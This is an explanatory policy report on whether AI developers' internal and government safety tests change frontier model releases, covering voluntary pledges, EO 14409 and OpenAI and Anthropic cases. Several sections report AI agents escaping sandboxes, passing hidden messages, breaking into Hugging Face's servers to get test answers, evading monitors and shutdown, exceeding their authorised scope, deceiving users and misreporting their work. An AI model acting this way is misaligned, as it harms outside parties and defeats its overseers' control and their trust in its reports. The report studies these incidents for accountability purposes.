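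For an AI model, the relevant rule is the one in force on the day of the test, which can be difficult to establish. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found nine cases in which a company had changed a file's text but kept the same address or version label. A dated archived copy is therefore better evidence than the framework now on the company's website.

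**Internal records** can show what decision-makers knew and which options they considered, and most large developers probably have them. Under Amazon's framework, for example, any result above a critical threshold goes to the senior vice-president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Senior leaders also review the tests of the safeguards when they decide whether to go ahead. A draft launch announcement, the test report and the minutes of that review would together nearly settle whether a test changed a release, although staff may write records differently if they expect outsiders to read them. After OpenAI held back Astra, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made", according to the Science Media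 Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

Comparing developers can come closest to showing what would have happened without a test. If two developers had similar models and faced similar pressures, but only one tested for a particular danger and only that one delayed its model, the test would be a likely cause. However, companies that choose to test may differ from the rest in other ways. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public documents showed that they had kept their commitments to the White House. The first group to sign averaged 69%, and the second 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspected that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also notes that developers apply different standards for how much risk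 is acceptable. The same test result may therefore count as a flag at one company and not at another.

A change in the law lets researchers compare developers' decisions before and after it. Suppose developers covered by a new law went from holding 20% of their flagged models to holding 50%, while developers outside it went from 20% to 40%. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the law added 10 percentage points, the difference between a 30-point rise and a 20-point rise. If the law covers every large developer, there is no such comparison group. There are also few cases to study. Zhu compared framework revisions before and after California's SB 53 took effect, and found that companies had failed to clearly identify 60% of the important changes before and 67% after. He had three revisions from before and five from after, and wrote that the figures "support no causal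 claim".

### Models that nobody counts

Many arguments about self-assessment rely on the share of flagged models that developers held back. This share can be misleading when outsiders don't know about every flagged model. Suppose outsiders know of six flagged models, and developers held back four of them, a rate of 67%. If developers also released eight models that outsiders didn't know were flagged, the true rate is 4 of 14, or 29%.

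The error can also run the other way. If developers had quietly held all eight of the unknown models, the true rate would be 12 of 14, or 86%. With *h* unknown holds and *r* unknown releases, the rate is

(4 + *h*) ÷ (6 + *h* + *r*).

A company has a reason to publicise holding a model back and to keep quiet about releasing a flagged one. But it may also hide a cancelled model to keep competitors from learning about it. With eight models missing from the list, the rate could be anywhere between 29% and 86%.

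Antidepressant trials provide a parallel. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held records of 74 trials of twelve older drugs, but researchers had published results from only 51, according to *A test for reporting bias in trial networks*. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive and that all but one of those appeared in a journal. So 51% of all the trials were positive, compared with 73% of the published ones. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. The researchers could count the missing trials because companies seeking approval had to give the FDA all their results.

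Even a complete list would only show how often models were held, which can be much more often than tests changed releases. Suppose three of the four held models would have been late anyway because they lacked computing power. Then the tests changed one release in 14, or 7%.

### Thresholds set after the results

A high rate is weak evidence that tests changed releases if developers choose their thresholds after seeing the results. Suppose the developers of the 14 models are willing to hold four and determined to release the other ten. If they set the thresholds so that only those four models cross them, they can report that they held 100% of flagged models, even though the tests may not have changed any release decision.

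A vague threshold leaves a developer similar discretion. Zhu found that Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but a later version mentioned only a substantial acceleration from historical rates. Zhu traced 306 important changes to existing commitments across the industry, and 75% of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Language models helped classify the changes, and no other person classified them independently. Showing that a company changed a rule to let a particular model through would also require evidence that it had seen the model's result before rewriting the rule.

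### Fixing a model before the final test

Tests can have a large effect on releases even when a developer holds back few flagged models. Suppose a developer trains ten models, and early tests find that eight of them give too much help with weapons. Engineers remove dangerous material from the training data and train the models to refuse such requests. Seven of the eight then pass the final test, and the developer releases the eighth despite its flag. The developer held back none of its flagged models, but its tests changed seven models before release.

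Outside testers may also see a model while the company can still change it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research.

Detecting such fixes requires results for the model from before and after the company added its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that leading developers rarely evaluated both versions. A good final result alone doesn't show that the safeguards worked. As *Mind the Mitigation Gap* points out, a model might appear safe only because it had little dangerous ability to begin with.

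Two results still do not prove that the fix worked outside the test. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily solve the problem. The company might also have made the same fix without a safety test, perhaps because business customers had complained. A claim that a test led to a fix therefore needs as much scrutiny as a claim that it led to a delay.

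### Questions to ask about a case

TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for education researchers, recommends setting out a timeline, the other choices available and the evidence for rival explanations. For a flagged model, the main questions are:

- What did the developer plan to do with the model, and when did it write the plan down?
- When did the decision-makers learn of the result, and had they already set the threshold?
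- Had earlier tests already led the developer to change the model?
- What changed after the result: the date, the users, the abilities on offer or the safeguards?
- What else happened around that time, and would it have been enough to change the plan?
- What ended the delay: a better test result, a new safeguard, more computing power or permission from officials?
- What happened to similar models that passed, and to competitors' models with similar results?

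## Government testing tools, guidance and pledges

Governments encourage companies to assess their own AI without threatening to fine them. They publish free testing software and guidance, collect answers to questionnaires, and ask companies to sign pledges or share a model before its release. Most of these measures concern how a company tests and manages its AI in general, and few deal directly with the decision to release a frontier model.

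### Self-testing tools

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and made its code open source in 2023. A company runs the software on its own system. Technical tests check, for example, whether a model treats groups of people differently, and a checklist covers how the company supervises the model. Singapore designed the first version for models that sort cases or predict numbers, such as a bank's model for judging loan applications, and it could not test chatbots.

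Early users of AI Verify included the frontier developers Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. But its tests do not measure the abilities that matter most in those developers' safety frameworks, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. The software also sets no pass mark, so each company decides what a poor result means.

Project Moonshot followed in 2024 and does work with large language models, the type behind chatbots. Users can put standard sets of questions to a model or attack it with prompts meant to make it misbehave. The tool suits companies choosing between other developers' models or checking a chatbot they have built on one.

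In 2025 Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested finished applications rather than the underlying models. A bank might postpone its chatbot after a poor result, but the developer of the underlying model would keep selling that model to other customers.

Inspect is closer to frontier testing. UK AISI released it in 2024 as open-source software for writing and running evaluations. The tester supplies a set of tasks, chooses which tools the model may use, and specifies how to score the answers. Others can then run the same code on another model and compare the results. METR uses Inspect, and Google DeepMind has released some of its tests for dangerous abilities in Inspect's format. The software includes no rule about releases, so a developer that held back a model after an Inspect test would be applying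 its own threshold.

Companies can use any of this software without telling anyone what they found. If a test led a company to delay a product, outsiders might never hear of it.

### Guidance, questionnaires and Japan's AI law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Wang and colleagues describe it as voluntary guidance that helps organisations identify, assess and manage risks. It is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, from hospitals to frontier developers. NIST advises users to decide whether development or deployment should go ahead, and to stop if the risks are unacceptable, but it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Companies do not have to send NIST their results, so the agency has no list of releases that its advice changed.

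The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they find risks and how they test and protect their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first participants included the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as several Japanese telecommunications companies. But their answers mostly describe general practices, and a company can explain how it tests models without disclosing how any one model performed. The scheme would be more informative about releases if the OECD asked developers which models they had delayed and why.

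Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that has no fines and is mainly meant to promote AI research and use. It covers companies that develop or use AI. They are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice. The law does not require developers to test a model before release or report the results, although a company may still change a product to avoid officials' attention.

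### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the commitments. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do. None of the commitments specified a test result that should stop a release. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

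Wang and colleagues later checked how far the companies had kept these promises. They took 30 yes-or-no indicators word for word from the commitments, such as whether a company tested its models internally and whether it had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched for evidence in material each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

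The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right because the other five companies met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21%.) The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, at 92%, partly because those without models that generate images or sound received the points automatically.

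A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. The researchers also scored some cases generously. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

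#### Why the scores do not measure release decisions

Suppose one company finds that its new model gives dangerous advice, publishes the result and releases the model anyway. Another company finds the same problem, cancels its model and tells nobody. The first company earns points for testing and reporting, and the second earns none. The first would therefore rank higher, even though only the second changed its release decision because of a test.

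The total also gives every indicator the same weight. A company could gain as much by supporting AI education for students as by testing its models for dangerous abilities. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies want to tell their customers anyway.

One indicator, whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, comes close to the release decision. Only Google and Inflection met it, in part because they had built safety assessments into their launch preparations, even though OpenAI had the highest total and Inflection's was only 37%. The researchers checked whether an assessment took place before launch, but not whether one had ever changed a launch.

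Finally, the scores describe the companies at a single date, about 17 months after the first of them signed. Some were already doing what they promised. OpenAI, for example, brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it signed. To estimate the pledge's effect, researchers would need a score from before July 2023, and preferably scores for similar companies that never signed. The follow-up reports that Wang and colleagues proposed, due six months after a commitment, would help supply this baseline if companies also described their earlier practices.

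### Access for the government before release

Before 2026, the US agency NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major models before and after release. But these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

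In May 2026 the Trump administration was negotiating a wider arrangement. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps" and partly to get their tools to people who defend computer systems. An early version of the resulting order allowed 90 days for voluntary review. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

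The official text of Executive Order 14409 is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs officials to set up a process with three steps:

- The government uses classified tests to assess a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
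- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen important systems. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, and the general public may wait longer. The developer can decline to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. The order does not specify what happens if a model does badly in the tests. The tests cover cyberattacks but not biological weapons or deception.

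The Congressional Research Service said this could fail if major developers refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

#### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, they had met the deadline and were discussing the next steps. But De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House said it would keep the framework secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a coalition of advocates was still asking Trump to publish it.

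The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within NIST, had published assessments of AI models. De Mooy cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing them. CAISI had no role in the order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a detailed account of a cyberattack test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. De Mooy accepts this but argues that the government could still publish the level of ability that triggers a review. Export controls have long worked similarly. Officials published the encryption key length or processor speed that brought a product under the rules, but kept their assessment methods classified.

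De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials cited a legal power to stop it. Officials would have to choose from a short list of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited delay, and give written reasons. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Outsiders could then at least count the releases that changed after a government review.

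#### Releases that the government affected

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest candidate for a release that this process changed. In the two months after Trump signed the order, while officials were still designing the framework, OpenAI limited access to the model for two weeks before opening it more widely. De Mooy describes this as part of an informal review process with no published criteria, in which the government applied pressure and companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

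Access to GPT-5.6 changed, but it is less clear why. Officials may have found a dangerous ability, or they may have wanted time to look for one, in which case the review itself delayed wider access rather than a test result. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without the results and the dates on which people learned of them. It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done on its own, since developers sometimes release a powerful model to a small group first for their own reasons.

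The June export control order had a much larger effect on Anthropic, whose most powerful models were unavailable for 19 days, according to De Mooy. But Anthropic had to obey that order, so the shutdown is not evidence about voluntary testing.

The shutdown may still have affected how other companies responded to voluntary requests. A developer that had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models could reasonably worry about refusing to share its own. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider what the suspension meant for companies' compliance with the new policy. The executive order contains no penalties, but if developers cooperated because they feared a similar order, the 30-day framework is a poor example of a scheme without penalties.

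This pressure has limits. De Mooy argues that the government cannot legally make companies hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence. It could instead let companies advertise that a model had completed the review, which would give them a commercial reason to take part. But customers might take this as proof that the model was safe, when officials had tested only for cyberattacks.

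Government testers can also change a product without delaying it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and that it had fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model's safeguards, because the testers found specific flaws and OpenAI described the repairs. But the competition view also predicts that developers will make such quick repairs, so this case cannot show how they would respond to a result that threatened a launch.

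### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Stan (2026) writes in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. She also relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text.

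The document has four main points, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out. Each company should:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
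- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive reports from everyone involved.

The third point would add a narrow outside check. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the original wording, which has the auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so Gallagher's objection to audits against undemanding standards applies here too.

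None of the four points calls for a company to hold back a model after a bad result. The second and fourth call for the company to fix problems, and fixing a serious one might take long enough to delay a launch, but the company still decides whether to wait. The four points also don't require it to publish the auditor's findings. The 2023 commitments went further, since their signatories agreed to report publicly on their systems' abilities and limitations.

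The pledge also has the same baseline problem as the earlier one. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies already did, or had already promised, some of the measures. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before it signed, so it may have had the White House meeting in mind, but it could not have been carrying out the pledge.

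#### Who would enforce it

Duball reported that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and said that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because the models were so complex. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI. Those agencies might catch a criminal who used a model, but the commitments give them no role in deciding whether a developer should release it.

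Trump did promise some supervision. He said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber and colleagues. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 4 October he announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force can ask companies what they have done, and they may not want to disappoint the president. This gives them a reason to comply, but its strength depends heavily on what he wants. On the day of the signing, Trump also promised that the government would not limit the development of AI.

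Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the agreement balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should trust companies so much to police themselves, and pointed to the recent cases in which AI models had broken into computer systems. The signatories left open whether the four points might later become law. According to Duball, Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was only "a start".

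### Auditors by the end of the year

The September document contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
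| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the agreement | End of January 2027 |

Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than those of 2023. For example, it is clearer whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December than whether it has "advanced" AI safety research. But the companies set no date for finishing an audit. They also have to hire the auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards, so the auditor may have little to check against at first. Because each company's standards are internal, one company's could be much weaker than another's.

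The wording on the board committees is weaker still. The companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported that the deadlines had been described as binding, but noted that nobody knew what would happen to a company that missed one.

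The agreement could still affect releases. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring did not work, the board committee would hear about it, and its members might insist on repairs before the next launch. They would also find it harder to claim later that they had not known about the problem. However, an auditor that the company chooses and pays may not be fully independent.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

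Two other declarations followed in Europe. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised outside testing and ways to shut down their models, but agreed no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, two companies could get the same test result, make opposite decisions, and both say they had kept their promises. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

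The Dumfries House Principles appeared in early December, after two months of talks that began when King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a house in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, drafted the ten principles. The companies that signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control, LaCasse reported, although it was unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are so general that one developer could cite them as a reason for delaying a model while another cited them when releasing a similar one.

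## Releases delayed, restricted or cancelled after internal tests

Voluntary pledges leave the release decision to the developer, so the best evidence on whether tests affect that decision is what developers have done with particular models. OpenAI has the fullest public record, because it published dated accounts of its Astra models in August and September 2026. The record begins with a break-in during the company's own testing.

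### The Hugging Face incident

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The agents worked inside sandboxes, which are virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents could download standard software from an internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents used this server to get out of the sandboxes.

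On 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent got the server to contact the internet on its behalf. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a server failure in early July did not realise that agents had been exchanging messages. Staff rebuilt the server and resumed their cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were sending messages and reaching the internet again.

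In one of those tests, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed online, exploited unknown flaws in its software, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and on 21 July the company disclosed that its models were responsible.

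OpenAI had run these capability tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to the models its customers use, and its system for monitoring models' written reasoning did not cover the tests. When staff later ran the current version of that system on the test records, they found that it would have alerted them more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

After an internal test went wrong and harmed another company, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed training of others. This was an unusual way for self-assessment to affect a company's plans, because no test score had crossed a threshold. A developer that skipped such tests would have avoided this incident, but would also have known less about how its models behave when a task seems impossible.

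### GPT-6 Astra

Astra took no part in the break-in. OpenAI intended to release the model but had not published a date. Tests in early August showed a large improvement in coding and cybersecurity, and on the night of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical capability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day and gave the framework's definition. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

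- without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them
- given only a broad goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

The framework's rule on halting development applies at the Critical level. OpenAI announced stricter security controls along with the finding. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them and let the rest continue.

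More evidence followed in August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so staff built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert assessment, Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web page. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

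#### What changed, and why

Accounts of this case often run several changes together. They began at different times and had different causes.

| Change | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning for models headed for release | Two weeks, starting in July | The Hugging Face incident |
| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | From 7 August; some work was still paused on 18 August | The test result |
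| Hold on a large training run for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | The incident and the test result |
| Stronger refusals and monitoring | August to the launch on 3 September | The incident and the test result |
| Limits on who could use the most advanced cybersecurity abilities | From the launch | The test result |

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the start of the two-week pause in July, before OpenAI had the August results. The Critical finding therefore cannot explain why the pause began, although it may have affected how much training resumed afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the incident and the finding as reasons for slowing down.

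OpenAI reported that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The expense makes it less likely that the slowdown was merely for publicity, but OpenAI had other reasons to spend the money. Its agents had just broken into another company's systems, and a second break-in could have been much worse.

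Without an original launch date, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long Astra's launch was delayed. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks", and 27 days passed between the first announcement and the launch.

Government pressure could also have influenced the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". This suggests that the company decided before officials asked it to. But the article also reported that officials had briefed selected companies that week on the new framework for reviewing models. OpenAI may have expected a review and decided to prepare for it.

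#### The restricted launch

OpenAI tied its access limits most directly to the test result. It released Astra to the public without the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Other defenders were to get those abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue, after the first testers, who included the US government. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a public version that would review code and fix flaws but refuse to write even a demonstration attack.

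A shortage of computing power is an unlikely explanation for the limits, because OpenAI restricted only one kind of work and left the rest of the model open. A commercial motive is harder to rule out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and a special tier for approved customers could help increase those sales. But OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits also blocked some legitimate work by agencies and businesses that wanted to repair their systems.

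OpenAI would probably have placed some restrictions on Astra even without the Critical finding in August. It had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February, when it first released a model it treated as High in that area. The effect of the finding is therefore the difference between Astra's limits and those another High model would have had.

OpenAI also reported better results from its safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden cybersecurity requests and Astra refused 91.5%. In other tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, staff gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These figures compare two different models, so they do not show how much of the improvement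 came from work OpenAI did after the August finding.

The case is good evidence that a test result affected who could use certain abilities, but weaker evidence that the result delayed the launch.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 and use it in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) reported that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

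Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported Jain's explanation that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its task without asking for further directions.

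The rule behind the decision is less clear than in August. GPT-6.1 failed because of how it behaved, whereas the High and Critical thresholds concern a model's capabilities. OpenAI said in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so staff probably applied an internal alignment standard. Outsiders cannot check whether that standard existed in the same form before OpenAI tested GPT-6.1.

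#### The week before the cancellation

Several other events could have led OpenAI to hold the model back. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned a new one.

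On 25 September the company made its disclosure about US government websites and, hours later, paused training for the second time in three months. Condon also reported that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. The White House meeting was days away.

These events might explain why OpenAI was cautious that week, but they don't easily explain why it singled out GPT-6.1. The company kept selling GPT-6 Astra, and on 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covered GPT-6.1 Terra, another model with the same version number. A company afraid only of bad publicity would have had reason to hold back every new model for a while.

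An earlier release suggests that both the incidents and the tests influenced OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in the summer, even though its tests showed that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended. GPT-6.1 had a similar fault. The fault may have been worse in GPT-6.1, but the company had also raised its alignment standards after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI needed the tests to know that GPT-6.1 fell short, but it might have accepted the same results if the incident had not happened.

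#### How much the cancellation cost

OpenAI abandoned the launch weeks before it was due. Jackson described the decision as "seemingly unilateral", which makes it one of the better examples of a company restraining itself when no official had publicly told it to.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, it was already selling a new leading model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on 3 September. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers who had expected GPT-6.1 in October waited 17 to 47 extra days for a successor, depending on when in October it would have launched. If GPT-6.2 was mostly GPT-6.1 with more training, OpenAI in effect delayed and repaired GPT-6.1. It gave up more work if it built GPT-6.2 separately.

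GPT-6.2 also had a reporting problem. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. So OpenAI does not always stop a release when a model gets a worse result than its predecessor. The size of the decline, or the combination of faults, must also matter.

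### Claude Opus 4 and its stronger safeguards

Anthropic provides a clearer case from 2025. Its scaling policy at the time defined ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own requirements for security and preventing misuse. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had this capability, it had to apply the ASL-3 protections.

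In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day. Their system card described a trial in which people without specialist training wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Participants who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet, and those who used Sonnet 4 scored about 1.7 times as high. Anthropic judged that it could no longer rule out this danger for Opus 4, so it released that model under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 rules.

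For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers. These are separate AI systems that scan conversations and block dangerous biological and chemical content. It also made its model weights harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held them. The protections had no planned end date.

Anthropic set the rule before it had the test result, and it launched Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, with the same public attention. Publicity or a recent incident therefore does not easily explain why only Opus 4 got the stronger protections. But Sonnet 4 was smaller and less capable, so Anthropic might have protected Opus 4 more heavily even without the test. Anthropic had been developing its classifiers for months and would probably have used them on some model before long, so the test result most likely determined which model got them first.

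Anthropic was still able to launch Opus 4, with the safeguards already in place, and most customers had no reason to ask about making weapons. All three views on self-assessment are consistent with a change that required the company to give up so little.

### Limits on Claude Mythos

A year later, in April 2026, Anthropic restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, but did not release the model to the public. The company's tests had shown that Mythos could find serious, previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks.

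Anthropic stated in the Mythos system card that its scaling policy had not required it to withhold the model from general release. Company leaders looked at the evidence and chose a limit themselves, whereas for Opus 4 a written rule linked the test result to the response. The Mythos case shows that a test can influence a release decision without a rule, but the lack of a rule also makes the decision hard to predict or check.

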